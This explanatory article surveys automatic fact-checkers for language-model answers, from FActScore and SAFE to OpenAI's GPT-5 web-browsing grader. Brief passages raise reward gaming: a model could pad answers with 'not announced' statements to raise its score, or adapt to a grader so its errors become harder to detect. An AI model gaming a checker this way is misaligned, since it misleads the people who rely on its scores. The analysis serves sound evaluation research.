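In the researchers' tests, adding repetitive or obvious material to biographies raised ordinary precision scores but not scores with Core. They had no human labels to compare with, so the tests don't show whether Core's scores are closer to the truth. Core also doesn't remove the incentive to be brief, since one specific, well-known fact would pass the filter.

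### SAFE: searching the web instead of one page

FActScore's estimator checks claims only against the subject's own Wikipedia page, which may omit true facts that appear elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues mention a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that names the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. The director's name appears on the film's page but not on Flaherty's.

SAFE, which Jerry Wei and others introduced in 2024, checks claims against Google Search. A language model first rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, then decides whether the claim is relevant to the question. SAFE then writes search queries, five per claim by default, and judges the claim from the results.

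Song and colleagues, who developed VeriScore, found problems with SAFE's relevance step. When they ran SAFE's extraction on five texts, it discarded 11 per cent of the 211 claims, but more than half of those discarded were relevant. For a question about what beautiful castles looked like inside, SAFE discarded the construction dates of a castle the answer gave as an example.

They also point out that SAFE's developers tested it only on FActScore's biographies. The developers compared SAFE with crowdworkers, but the human labels for those biographies came from the freelance fact-checkers, who had to use Wikipedia. SAFE could search the whole web, so when its verdict differed from the human one, the reason may be that it had more evidence. The comparison is therefore a weak basis for concluding that automatic checkers beat lay raters who can search for themselves.

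Zhao and colleagues ran a fairer test. Three annotators with full internet access judged 786 claims from biographies, and the majority vote was the reference label. BAFE in the table is the researchers' own checker.

| Checker | Agreement with annotators | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 40 seconds |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

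FActScore did poorly largely because the annotators could accept a claim on evidence that its estimator never saw. BAFE first compares each claim with a Wikipedia page, and runs a single Google search only if the page doesn't support the claim. It needed far fewer searches than SAFE and still agreed with the annotators more often. Zhao and colleagues think it agreed more often because search snippets often lack context and SAFE's repeated searches return many duplicate and irrelevant results.

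However, BAFE rechecks only rejected claims, which is a weakness. Its search can find support for a true claim that Wikipedia omits, but it can't catch a false claim that the first step accepted. That is a reasonable tradeoff when most claims are true, as they are in GPT-4o's biographies, but it will tend to raise scores.

### VeriScore: counting only claims that evidence could settle

FActScore and SAFE extract nearly everything in an answer, which works tolerably for biographies but badly for most other writing. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better" from ordinary text. It also split one sentence about a museum into four overlapping claims: Longwood House is a place, it is a Napoleonic museum, it is one of the best, and it is one of the best in the world. The first three add little to the fourth, but each counts as much as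 any other claim in the answer.

VeriScore extracts only claims that can be checked against evidence. Each claim describes a single event or state, with the details needed to identify it. A language model extracts the claims one sentence at a time, using up to three sentences before it and one after as context. VeriScore extracted 1.9 claims per sentence from GPT-4's answers to history questions and 0.03 per sentence from its short stories. Three annotators compared the two systems' claims and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements.

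Claim size also affects the score. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" is one claim for VeriScore, so if the year is wrong, the whole claim fails. A checker that splits it into three would give two-thirds of the credit. Scores from different checkers are therefore hard to compare, even when the checkers use the same evidence. Extraction can also go wrong when a sentence is ambiguous. Claimify, a Microsoft system described in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, extracts a claim only when there is high confidence in the interpretation of the text.

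Like SAFE, VeriScore combines precision with a measure of how much the answer covers. If S is the number of supported claims and P is precision, then:

R = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

K is the number of supported claims an answer needs to get full marks for coverage. Suppose K is 3 for questions about buildings. The one-sentence answer about the Marlow Street library has P = 1 and R = 1/3, so it scores 0.50. The full answer has two supported claims out of four, so P = 1/2 and R = 2/3, and it scores higher, at 0.57, despite its errors. A refusal has no supported claims and scores 0, whereas FActScore would exclude it.

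Song and colleagues measure coverage against K, which they set to the median number of claims across all the models they test, so a model's score can fall because other models make more claims. Two versions of GPT-3.5 averaged 43.5 and 56.0, and the researchers attribute the lower score to shorter answers, about 9 sentences compared with 16. *Only Say What You Know* instead sets K to the median number of supported claims, which is more lenient.

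A bigger limitation is that many claims can be checked in principle, but not from search snippets. For example, a search might confirm that Chuck Norris won a karate championship in 1968 and that he had a reputation, but not that the victory "solidified" it. Song and colleagues took 15 claims that their annotators had found inconclusive, read the full web pages and searched again. They confirmed one claim and found weak evidence against another. Two were too vague to check, and the other 11 remained unresolved. VeriScore counts all such claims as unsupported, so it penalises a model for explaining causes and connections as well as for making things up.

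The original version was also expensive. Using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to score 400 answers cost $1,038, or about $2.60 each, not far below the $4 that Min and colleagues paid for a human to check a biography. Song and colleagues then trained smaller open models to do the same work. *VeriFastScore* went further by training one small model to extract and check all the claims in an answer together.

### Checkers that decide what to search for next

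All of these checkers follow a fixed sequence of steps. Newer ones read the first results before deciding what to look for next. *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025; published version July 2026) describes a checker for short answers to factual questions. The checker first searches using only the question, so that a wrong answer can't influence that search. It summarises up to three results, notes whether they support or contradict the answer and what is still missing, and uses the note to write the next query. After three rounds, a language model reads the full record and judges the answer true or false.

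The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The table shows results when GPT-4o mini both answered the questions and judged the answers. The questions came from AmbigQA, whose questions are often ambiguous, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

| What the judge can do | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
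| No search | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| One search | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| One search with summary and note | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Three rounds | 0.91 | 0.70 |

A judge without search tends to accept whatever it reads, and the first search brings the largest improvement. Agreement with human judges also depends on the search engine, falling from 0.91 to 0.70 on AmbigQA when the researchers replaced Google with Tavily. The human judges were three graduate researchers who could see the dataset's reference answers, so these figures mostly show how well SAGE recovers answers that somebody had already written down.

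Badshah and colleagues also examined 100 cases in which SAGE disagreed with the human majority. The most common cause was faulty reasoning from accurate evidence, which accounted for 32 cases. Another 23 came from misinterpretation of the question, and 15 from too little evidence being found. Better search would help with those 15 cases but do little for the 32 reasoning errors.

SAGE gets its search strategy from written instructions, whereas *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to choose at each step whether to search, open a page, or stop and give a verdict. The model judges single claims and has four possible verdicts, including separate ones for conflicting and insufficient evidence. It can't open professional fact-checking sites or pages published after the claim, which stops it from looking up somebody else's verdict.

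First, a larger model checked claims while GPT-5.1 reviewed its steps and corrected the bad ones before they took effect. The researchers kept 4,361 of these records, all with correct verdicts, and trained the small model to imitate them. Then they used reinforcement learning on claims that the small model had got wrong at least once in three attempts. A correct verdict earned 1 point, and efficient searching earned up to 0.15 more. Runs with three or fewer searches and page visits couldn't earn this bonus, so that it wouldn't reward stopping too early. Claims whose correct verdict was "not enough information" counted one and a half times as much, because the model otherwise learned almost nothing from them.

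Wang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 70.4 per cent across six datasets, the highest of the systems they tested. Averaging the results separately for datasets that did and did not supply training claims shows where the lead comes from.

| System | Three datasets used in training | Three other datasets | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFC | 84.1% | 56.7% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.4 with web search | 73.8% | 56.1% | 65.0% |
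| GPT-5.4 without search | 58.9% | 53.8% | 56.3% |

The test claims were separate from the training claims, so OpenFC hadn't memorised the answers. But on unfamiliar datasets, its lead over GPT-5.4 with search nearly disappears. It may have partly learned each dataset's conventions, such as how much disagreement counts as "conflicting". On health claims, GPT-5.4 was more accurate without search, at 61.5 per cent against 55.9 with it. These figures aren't comparable with SAFE's 84.5 per cent, because choosing between several verdicts on disputed public claims is harder than choosing between two on facts from biographies.

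Neither SAGE nor OpenFC splits long answers into claims, so a developer would need a separate extraction step to use either on a biography. OpenFC makes about nine searches and page visits per claim. ChatGPT's biographies in the FActScore study averaged 35 claims, so checking one of average length would take more than 300 searches and page visits.

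## Wikipedia and the web as the standard of truth

FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore take their evidence from Wikipedia or Google. If the relevant page is wrong, out of date or missing, these methods can carry out every step correctly and still return the wrong verdict.

### Where Wikipedia contradicts itself

Software can look for passages in Wikipedia that disagree with each other, even though nobody can compare the whole encyclopedia with the facts. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CLAIRE that does this. In one example, about two Brazilian architects, the article on Oscar Niemeyer gave Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article gives his birth date as 27 February 1902, which would make him 34 for most of that year.

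CLAIRE looks for evidence that contradicts a claim, so it has to keep searching even after finding a page that supports the claim, when an ordinary checker could stop. It starts with a single fact from an article. A language model searches an index of Wikipedia's text and tables, reads up to 15 passages and decides what to search for next, for up to ten steps. It can also look up how similarly named people or things differ, or get an explanation of a technical term. It then gives the fact an inconsistency score between 0 and 1, and a person reviews the evidence to decide whether the contradiction is real.

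To estimate how common contradictions are, the researchers drew 700 random facts from a copy of English Wikipedia dated 1 November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and manual review confirmed 23, or 3.3 per cent. For a share p in a sample of n facts, the 99 per cent confidence interval is:

p ± 2.576 √( p(1 − p)/n ) = 0.033 ± 0.017

That gives a range of 1.6 to 5.0 per cent, or 37.6 million to 121.9 million facts across the whole encyclopedia. Semnani and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed contradictions among the other 656 facts.

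The 3.3 per cent figure is the share of sampled statements that another passage contradicts, which is different from the share of Wikipedia that is wrong. The false statement in a contradiction may be the one outside the sample, and errors that no other passage contradicts aren't counted. Some contradictions also involve no error. In a separate collection of 331, about 11 per cent came from different definitions of the same term. More than half were numerical, and 23 per cent involved numbers that differed by one, often dates or years.

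For subjects that Wikipedia covers well, contradictions are probably a smaller problem than the checkers' own mistakes. The best checker in Zhao and colleagues' comparison disagreed with human annotators on about 11 per cent of claims.

Contradictions cause more problems in test sets, which treat a single passage as decisive. Semnani and colleagues estimate that Wikipedia also contradicts 7.3 per cent of the claims labelled as supported in FEVEROUS, a test set with labels based on Wikipedia. One such claim is about François de Bourbon-Montpensier, who received the title of Châtellerault in 1515. A table elsewhere in Wikipedia wrongly gives the date as 1492, the year he was born. A checker that found this table and read it correctly would reject the claim and lose a point.

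The researchers found the same problem in 4.0 per cent of examples from AmbigQA, one of the question sets used to test SAGE. A gap of two or three points between checkers on these sets may therefore be partly due to the checkers happening to find different articles.

### People, places and languages with little coverage

A checker that relies on Wikipedia has little evidence to support even true claims about people who have no article there. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026) reports that women and people of colour are less likely to have Wikipedia articles than similarly notable white men.

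Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, also has large gaps by nationality. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) gives ratios of 0.57 for women and 0.27 for people with Global South nationalities, where a ratio below 1 means under-representation. These ratios probably reflect both who had the chance to become well known and the choices Wikidata's editors made. FActScore's original test couldn't reveal such gaps because Min and colleagues asked only about people who had Wikipedia pages.

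Coverage also depends on language. In *Multi-FAct*, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) replaced the English Wikipedia articles on 157 people from the FActScore study with translations of articles in eight other languages. The scores were closer to the human scores with French, Spanish and German articles than with Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic ones. Longer articles gave smaller errors, and combining the articles from all eight languages brought the error close to zero.

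However, the experiment favoured English because the human labels came from checks against English Wikipedia. A Korean article got no credit for true facts that the English one left out. The experiment still shows that a short article makes a poor reference, and many local politicians have no English article to use instead.

Web search has similar gaps. *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that Google returned nothing for 54.8 per cent of medical queries in Basque and 31.4 per cent in Kazakh, but returned results for every query in English. Cohere's search returned nothing for only 17.7 per cent of the Basque queries and 22.1 per cent of the Kazakh ones, so part of the gap comes from the search engine rather than the web. A checker that searched in Basque would probably return more "not enough information" verdicts than one checking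 the same claims in English.

### An approved list of sources

A developer can decide in advance which sites count as evidence, instead of accepting whatever a search engine returns. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* for JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese test set. They took 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance is free. For each question, they collected answers from two language models chosen at random from a pool of eleven. They used one of the eleven to split all the answers into claims.

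For each claim, the researchers searched Google and kept up to ten pages from a list of 1,397 permitted domains. The list has four groups, each vetted by an outside institution. Three professional annotators then used the pages to judge 1,913 claims, at a cost of about $7.50 per claim.

| Group | What it covers | Who does the vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Domains reserved for government, universities, companies and other organisations | The domain registry |
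| Media | 73 newspapers, broadcasters and other media organisations | Their trade association |
| Companies | Sites of 1,029 listed companies | The Tokyo Stock Exchange |
| Wikipedia references | 322 domains that Japanese Wikipedia cites repeatedly | Wikipedia's editors |

An allowlist is stricter than a blocklist, which lets in any bad site that nobody has listed yet. But most of this vetting checks who runs a site, not whether its pages are accurate. For example, the registry confirms that a company exists, but the company can publish whatever it likes about its products. About a quarter of the pages that annotators used as evidence were on domains reserved for companies.

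### A date for every verdict

The answers to 46 per cent of the questions can change over time. One is whether Apple's Vision Pro headset has a Formula 1 app, and the answer could change from no to yes at any time. Niwa and colleagues therefore gave every claim a reference time, the date for which its label holds. This is usually the day they collected the evidence, unless the claim specifies a time.

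They then tested six language models as checkers, with and without the date in the instructions, and scored them with macro-F1, which averages F1 over the three verdicts. Adding the date changed scores by up to 0.063, raising them in some settings and lowering them in others, and the change was significant for only three of the models.

A reference time makes the label precise, but it doesn't remove old pages from the evidence. A page last updated in 2023 can still appear in a search in 2026. When checkers had to choose among several pages, the researchers gave them each page's address and an extract, but no separate publication date. The checkers therefore might not be able to identify the most recent page, even though they had the reference date.

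### Pages that give away the verdict

Niwa and colleagues left two fact-checking sites off the allowlist to reduce verdict leakage, in which a checker copies someone else's verdict instead of weighing the evidence. OpenFC can't open fact-checking sites, for the same reason.

The mere existence of a fact-check is evidence that a claim is false. *Fact-check?* (2026) draws on 118,112 claims that 39 fact-checking organisations reviewed between 1995 and 2025. Only 8.0 per cent were rated true or mostly true. On claims like these, an automatic checker could do well by answering "false" whenever it found a fact-check, without reading it.

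Blocking such pages can also remove useful evidence. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) describes a search that excluded well-known American fact-checking sites and any result containing words such as "debunk". With these restrictions, the researchers found no evidence for 667 claims.

The exclusions make sense for testing how well a checker reasons. In everyday use, though, a professional fact-check may be the best evidence available, and a developer has little reason to block it. These tests may therefore underestimate how well a checker handles famous false claims.

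### When no page settles a claim

The JSFactCheckBench annotators labelled 929 claims as supported, 250 as refuted and 559 as "not enough information". The remaining 175, such as value judgements, were unverifiable. Excluding these, the 559 unsettled claims make up almost a third of the claims, so the result depends heavily on how a developer counts them.

| Treatment of the 559 unsettled claims | Calculation | Share that pass |
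|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 929 / 1,738 | 53.5% |
| Leave them out | 929 / 1,179 | 78.8% |
| Count them as acceptable | 1,488 / 1,738 | 85.6% |

Every row uses the same answers, evidence and labels. If the annotators' other labels are right, between 53.5 and 85.6 per cent of the claims are true, but the labels can't narrow that range. FActScore and VeriScore use the strictest rule, while a reward that penalises only contradicted claims uses the most lenient.

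The choice of how to count unsettled claims can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose each makes 100 claims. Model A has 60 supported, 10 contradicted and 30 unsettled, and model B has 70 supported, 20 contradicted and 10 unsettled. Model B scores higher, 70 to 60, if unsettled claims count as wrong, but model A scores higher, 90 to 80, if they count as acceptable.

Nearly all the unsettled claims had at least one page for the annotators to read, but the pages didn't settle the question. Only two of the 1,913 claims had no pages. The guidelines give the example of a claim that the baseball player Shohei Ohtani was born at 21:03 on 5 July 1994, which may well be true, but few sources would record the minute. A broader search might settle some of the others, since the annotators saw at most ten pages per claim and the researchers had excluded PDFs.

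The annotators made an exception for claims that something had *not* happened, labelling them as supported if no page mentioned the event. For example, the claim that Japan's weather agency hasn't announced extreme heat for April 2024 passes if the search finds no such announcement. This is sensible for public announcements, which usually leave a record, but less so for events that the permitted sites might not report. A model rewarded under this rule could raise its score by adding statements that various things have not been announced.

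### Mistakes on the claims that matter most

Annotators also labelled how each claim related to the question. If a model is asked whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, the false claim that it normally costs money would be a main claim, because it answers the question directly. A statement about hospital charges afterwards would be supplementary. Supplementary claims outnumber main ones by about 2.5 to 1, so they largely determine any overall score.

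All six checkers were less accurate on main claims, even with text from the page that the annotators had used.

| Checker | Main claims | Supplementary claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 56.3% | 68.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 64.8% | 72.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 69.7% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 74.7% |
| LLM-jp-4 | 71.0% | 74.6% |

The gap is statistically significant for only three of the checkers (Llama, Mistral and Sonnet 5), but its direction is the same for all six. The two groups have almost identical shares of supported, refuted and unsettled claims, so the mix of labels doesn't explain the gap. A developer choosing a checker by overall accuracy would pick Sonnet 5, which scored highest at 74.6 per cent but did significantly worse than GPT-5.1 on the claims that answer the question.

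The four smaller, open models checked claims much worse when they were also given the full question and answer. LLM-jp-4 labelled 54 per cent of claims as supported when given the deciding passage, the claim and the date, and 93 per cent when also given the answer that the claim came from. Niwa and colleagues suggest that these models treated the surrounding answer as evidence, although they were instructed not to. Lay raters make a similar mistake when their overall impression of an answer affects their judgement of its facts.

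The checkers also differed more when they had to find the evidence themselves. Given only the claim and the passage that settled it, all six had macro-F1 scores between 0.69 and 0.77. When they had to find that passage in up to ten pages, scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.71, although GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 did almost as well as when they read only the right page. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports that replacing search results with evidence chosen by annotators raised language models' accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points.

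### Sources that disagree

A search can also return conflicting evidence, which may be good on both sides or on only one. For example, Google returned conflicting reports from the BBC and Iran's Mehr News Agency for the claim that the footballer Paul Pogba quit the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism.

Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, measured how often web pages disagree about a claim. They turned 3,180 claims from fact-checking datasets into yes-or-no questions and collected the top ten Google results for each. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 claims, about 19 per cent, and human annotators confirmed a conflict for 287. Fact-checkers tend to choose disputed claims, so conflicts are probably less common for claims in ordinary chatbot answers.

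The researchers then tested several ways of reaching a verdict on these claims. One was to have a model judge each passage separately and take a majority vote. This scored 82.9 per cent on the 287 confirmed conflicts with each of three language models. A checker that always answered "no" would score almost as well, at 82.2 per cent, because "no" was the correct answer for 236 of the conflicts.

Giving the models a description of each source's reliability and bias raised their accuracy by about one to three points when they answered directly. Removing unreliable sources beforehand made almost no difference. Ge and colleagues suggest that strict filtering can remove evidence needed to recognise a misleading claim, and that the most credible source isn't always the most relevant. An allowlist could exclude useful evidence for the same reasons.

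People found these conflicts hard too. In a small test with 20 claims, four language-technology researchers were right only about half the time and often answered "unsure".

Some checkers have a separate verdict for conflicting evidence. The one in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) can return "conflicting evidence" only if it has identified passages on both sides. It can return "supported" or "refuted" only if it has classified at least one passage that way with a confidence of 0.6 or more. If a verdict fails these tests, the program replaces it with "not enough information". This prevents some unjustified verdicts, but "not enough information" can then result from a failure by the checker as well as from a gap in the evidence.

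### Machine-written and planted pages

More and more web pages are written by the same kind of AI whose output the checkers are meant to check. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They used two AI detectors and corrected for their errors, partly by running them on pages from before 2022, when there was little AI text. They estimate that about 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, and that this share had grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025.

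The share varies by type of site, from 29.5 per cent on .com domains to 5.8 per cent on .gov domains. It was 11.6 per cent on the most widely linked sites and 27.5 per cent on the least linked. If search engines favour widely linked sites, a checker will retrieve less AI text than the overall figure suggests. But checking claims about small towns and little-known people often depends on obscure sites. The local website that wrongly credited Edith Crane with the Marlow Street library is the kind of page most likely to contain AI text.

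These figures measure who wrote the text, not whether it is true, and an AI-edited page can be accurate. The danger for a checker is circular evidence. If a model invents a fact and someone publishes it, a checker that later finds the page will count the invention as supported. Several such pages may look like independent confirmation even if they all repeat the same model's mistake.

Vetted sources can also contain AI-generated text. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 195 of 7,251 open-access medical articles, or 2.7 per cent. Only six of the 195 disclosed AI use. Some of the flags may be false alarms, but an automatic checker that treats journals as reliable can't depend on disclosure to identify articles with AI-generated text.

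People can also publish false pages on purpose. A checker that takes a majority vote is easy to fool, because an attacker only needs enough false pages to outnumber the accurate ones in the search results. An allowlist of permitted sites would stop most of these attempts, as long as the attacker couldn't publish on one of those sites.

### Why these sources are still worth using

The main advantage of Wikipedia and the web over lay ratings is that anybody can inspect the evidence. A lay rater may call a claim inaccurate without explaining why, whereas a checker can link to the page it used. Niwa and colleagues tested how much this helps by giving two new annotators 50 claims and the passages behind the original verdicts. Both annotators' labels agreed with the original on 94 per cent of the claims. Annotators can agree on what a passage shows even if the passage is false, but access to the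 passage lets other people find out where a wrong verdict came from.

Anybody can also correct Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues had eight experienced editors spend half an hour looking for contradictions in one article with CLAIRE, and half an hour on another with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. The editors found 64.7 per cent more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE. The study was small, and the researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several contradictions, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. Editors have also resolved many of the contradictions in an earlier test set, which used ones that Wikipedia's editors had tagged.

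Wikipedia's uneven coverage also has to be compared with the alternatives. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) acknowledges that Wikipedia's coverage varies greatly between languages, but still calls it one of the most comprehensive public sources in many languages. A lay rater who speaks Bengali could fill some of the gaps from personal knowledge, but others would have trouble verifying the rater's verdict.

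Corrections help only if the checker uses the corrected page. Researchers often work from a fixed copy of Wikipedia, as Semnani and colleagues did, so that others can reproduce their results. That copy keeps every error it contained when it was saved, so a model trained against it can keep earning rewards for repeating a mistake that editors have already fixed.

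## OpenAI's web-browsing grader for GPT-5

A checker that searches the live web can pick up a correction soon after someone makes it. OpenAI used checkers of this kind to evaluate GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes two tests of factual accuracy. One uses prompts like those people send to ChatGPT, and the other uses public test questions. In both, a language model with web access (the "grader") decides which claims are wrong.

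### Errors in everyday ChatGPT answers

For the ChatGPT test, the models could browse the web, as they do in ChatGPT by default. The grader looked for major and minor factual errors in each answer. OpenAI defines the hallucination rate as the share of factual claims that contain a major or minor error, and also reports the share of answers with at least one major error.

OpenAI compared gpt-5-main, a fast model for everyday questions, with its predecessor GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, with its predecessor o3. The table combines the figures from OpenAI's chart with an estimate of the number of wrong claims per answer, calculated as c × e/(1 − e), where c is the number of correct claims in the answer and e is the error rate.

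| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 |

OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking had a 65 per cent lower hallucination rate and 78 per cent fewer answers with a major error than o3. For gpt-5-main, the reductions from GPT-4o were 26 and 44 per cent.

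Part of the improvement comes from making fewer claims. Both new models made about 1.3 fewer claims per answer than their predecessors. At o3's error rate, that alone would remove 0.16 wrong claims per answer, about a fifth of the actual fall of 0.78. For gpt-5-main, the share calculated the same way is more than two-fifths. These shares are probably too low. Zhao and colleagues found that a model moves on to less reliable facts as its answer gets longer, so stopping earlier can also reduce the error rate per claim.

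Still, gpt-5-thinking made only half a correct claim fewer per answer, while making over two-thirds fewer wrong claims. The benefit is less clear for gpt-5-main, which made 0.9 fewer correct claims per answer and only 0.4 fewer wrong ones. Whether users were better off depends on how useful the missing claims were, which the grader didn't measure.

### Listing claims, then checking them ten at a time

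The other test uses questions from FActScore and LongFact. The LongFact questions are machine-written and ask for detailed answers about particular things or broad concepts. o3 grades the answers in two steps, and OpenAI published the instructions for both.

In the first step, o3 lists the real-world factual claims in the answer, each as a sentence that makes sense alone. It ignores fiction and lists repeated claims only once, so a model gets no extra credit for repeating a claim. Trivial claims still count. In OpenAI's example, a two-sentence answer about Barack Obama produces six claims, including that he is an American politician. Claims must also be relevant, but this rule is loose, since a claim qualifies if its subject is related to anything the question mentions.

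In the second step, o3 receives ten claims at a time, along with the question and the full answer. It can run up to three searches per claim and use one source for several claims. It labels each claim true, false or unsure, giving its reasons, links and extracts. "Unsure" is for ambiguous claims and inconclusive evidence. OpenAI doesn't explain how "unsure" claims affect the error rate, although that choice can change a score a lot, as it did with the unsettled claims in JSFactCheckBench.

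The instructions also tell o3 not to penalize a model for mistakes o3 made in the first step, when it listed the claims. If an answer says that a library opened "around 1911" and o3 lists the claim as "in 1911", evidence that it opened in 1912 contradicts the claim but not the answer, so o3 shouldn't count an error. o3 has to see the full answer to apply this rule, which could bias its verdicts. The smaller checkers that Niwa and colleagues tested accepted far too many claims when they could see the answer, though a stronger model such as o3 may be less prone to this.

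OpenAI tested the answering models both with and without web access. When a model had no web access, the grader, o3, had to ignore any statement about what is available online, such as "no reliable information is available on the web". A model might use such a statement to admit that it doesn't know something, and the rule stops the grader from penalising it for that.

With and without browsing, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. o3 also graded the answers, including its own. If it made some of the same mistakes when grading, it may have missed those errors, which would make GPT-5's lead look smaller than it was.

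The gain was much smaller on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with reference answers. The models had no web access for this test.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The last column is the remainder after subtracting the other two, presumably the questions the model declined to answer. The new models answered about as many questions correctly as the old ones, and made fewer errors mainly because they declined more often. On an open-ended question, a model can leave out a doubtful fact without appearing to decline the question. Much of the fivefold improvement may therefore come from better judgement about what to leave out, not from greater knowledge.

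### What 75 per cent agreement can show

To check the grader from the ChatGPT test, OpenAI had people independently assess claims that the grader had extracted, and they agreed with it on 75 per cent of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did, which gave the company confidence in using it. OpenAI doesn't say whether these people were lay raters, professional fact-checkers or subject experts, so we can't tell from this result whether the grader is more accurate than any one of those groups. OpenAI also reports no human check of the two-step method with o3.

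Suppose that both sides label every claim either true or false. Let a be the share of claims that both judge correctly, d the share on which they disagree, and s the share of disagreements in which the grader is right. In each disagreement exactly one side is right, so:

grader's accuracy = a + ds

people's accuracy = a + d(1 − s)

grader's lead = d(2s − 1)

With 75 per cent agreement, d is 0.25. The table shows the grader's lead for different values of s, and each side's accuracy under two assumptions about the verdicts they agree on.

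| Disagreements the grader wins | Grader's lead | Grader / people, if all shared verdicts are right | Grader / people, if one in ten shared verdicts is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −5 points | 85% / 90% | 77.5% / 82.5% |
| 50% | 0 points | 87.5% / 87.5% | 80% / 80% |
| 60% | 5 points | 90% / 85% | 82.5% / 77.5% |
| 80% | 15 points | 95% / 80% | 87.5% / 72.5% |
| 100% | 25 points | 100% / 75% | 92.5% / 67.5% |

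The lead doesn't depend on a, so inspecting disagreements can show which side is more accurate, but not how accurate either is. If both sides rely on the same mistaken web page, they agree, and nobody rechecks the claim. Inspecting disagreements also misses errors in claims that the grader never extracted, because the people judged only the claims on its list.

OpenAI doesn't report s, and a grader can find more errors than people do while winning fewer than half of the disagreements. Here is an invented example with 100 disagreements:

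| Who calls the claim wrong | Claim really is wrong | Claim is right |
|---|---|---|
| Only the grader | 35 | 45 |
| Only the people | 15 | 5 |

The grader correctly identifies 35 errors that the people missed, while they identify only 15 that it missed. But it also raises 45 false alarms, and is right in only 40 of the 100 cases where the two disagree. If these cases were a quarter of all claims, the grader would be 5 percentage points less accurate than the people. To rule this out, OpenAI would also have to publish the number of false alarms.

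The result also depends on the judgement of the people who inspected the disagreements. OpenAI doesn't say who they were or whether they knew which verdict came from the grader. If each side was right in half of the disagreements, but the inspectors wrongly favoured the grader in a fifth of the cases where it was wrong, s would appear to be 60 per cent and the grader would appear to have a 5-point lead that it didn't have.

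The 75 per cent agreement is also surprisingly low. In the ChatGPT test, the grader found errors in at most 12.9 per cent of any model's claims. Two raters who each marked a random 10 per cent of claims as wrong would agree 82 per cent of the time, mostly on claims neither had marked. Perhaps the validation sample contained more errors than ordinary answers do, or the grader and the people objected to different claims. The people may also have had an "unsure" option. If so, both sides could be wrong when they disagreed, and the formula for the lead would no longer hold. OpenAI doesn't describe the sample or the options people were given.

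### Whether the comparison between models survives

False alarms probably don't invalidate the comparison between o3 and gpt-5-thinking. The grader flagged only 4.5 per cent of gpt-5-thinking's claims, so at most 4.5 per cent of them could be false alarms. If false alarms were equally common for o3, they would make gpt-5-thinking's relative improvement look smaller than it was.

The grader would overstate the newer model's improvement if that model's errors were harder to spot. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of o3's wrong claims but only half of gpt-5-thinking's. Ignoring false alarms, the true error rates would be 15.9 and 9 per cent, a reduction of 43 per cent rather than the measured 65.

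Such a gap could appear if the newer model had adapted to the grader during training. OpenAI describes the grader only as an evaluation tool and doesn't say that it supplied a training reward. The company says GPT-5's training focused on reducing hallucinations but doesn't explain how. By contrast, it says it used scores for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, as a reward signal. That OpenAI disclosed this reward but not one based on factuality is weak evidence that the factuality grader wasn't used as a reward.

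### Factuality in the 2026 system cards

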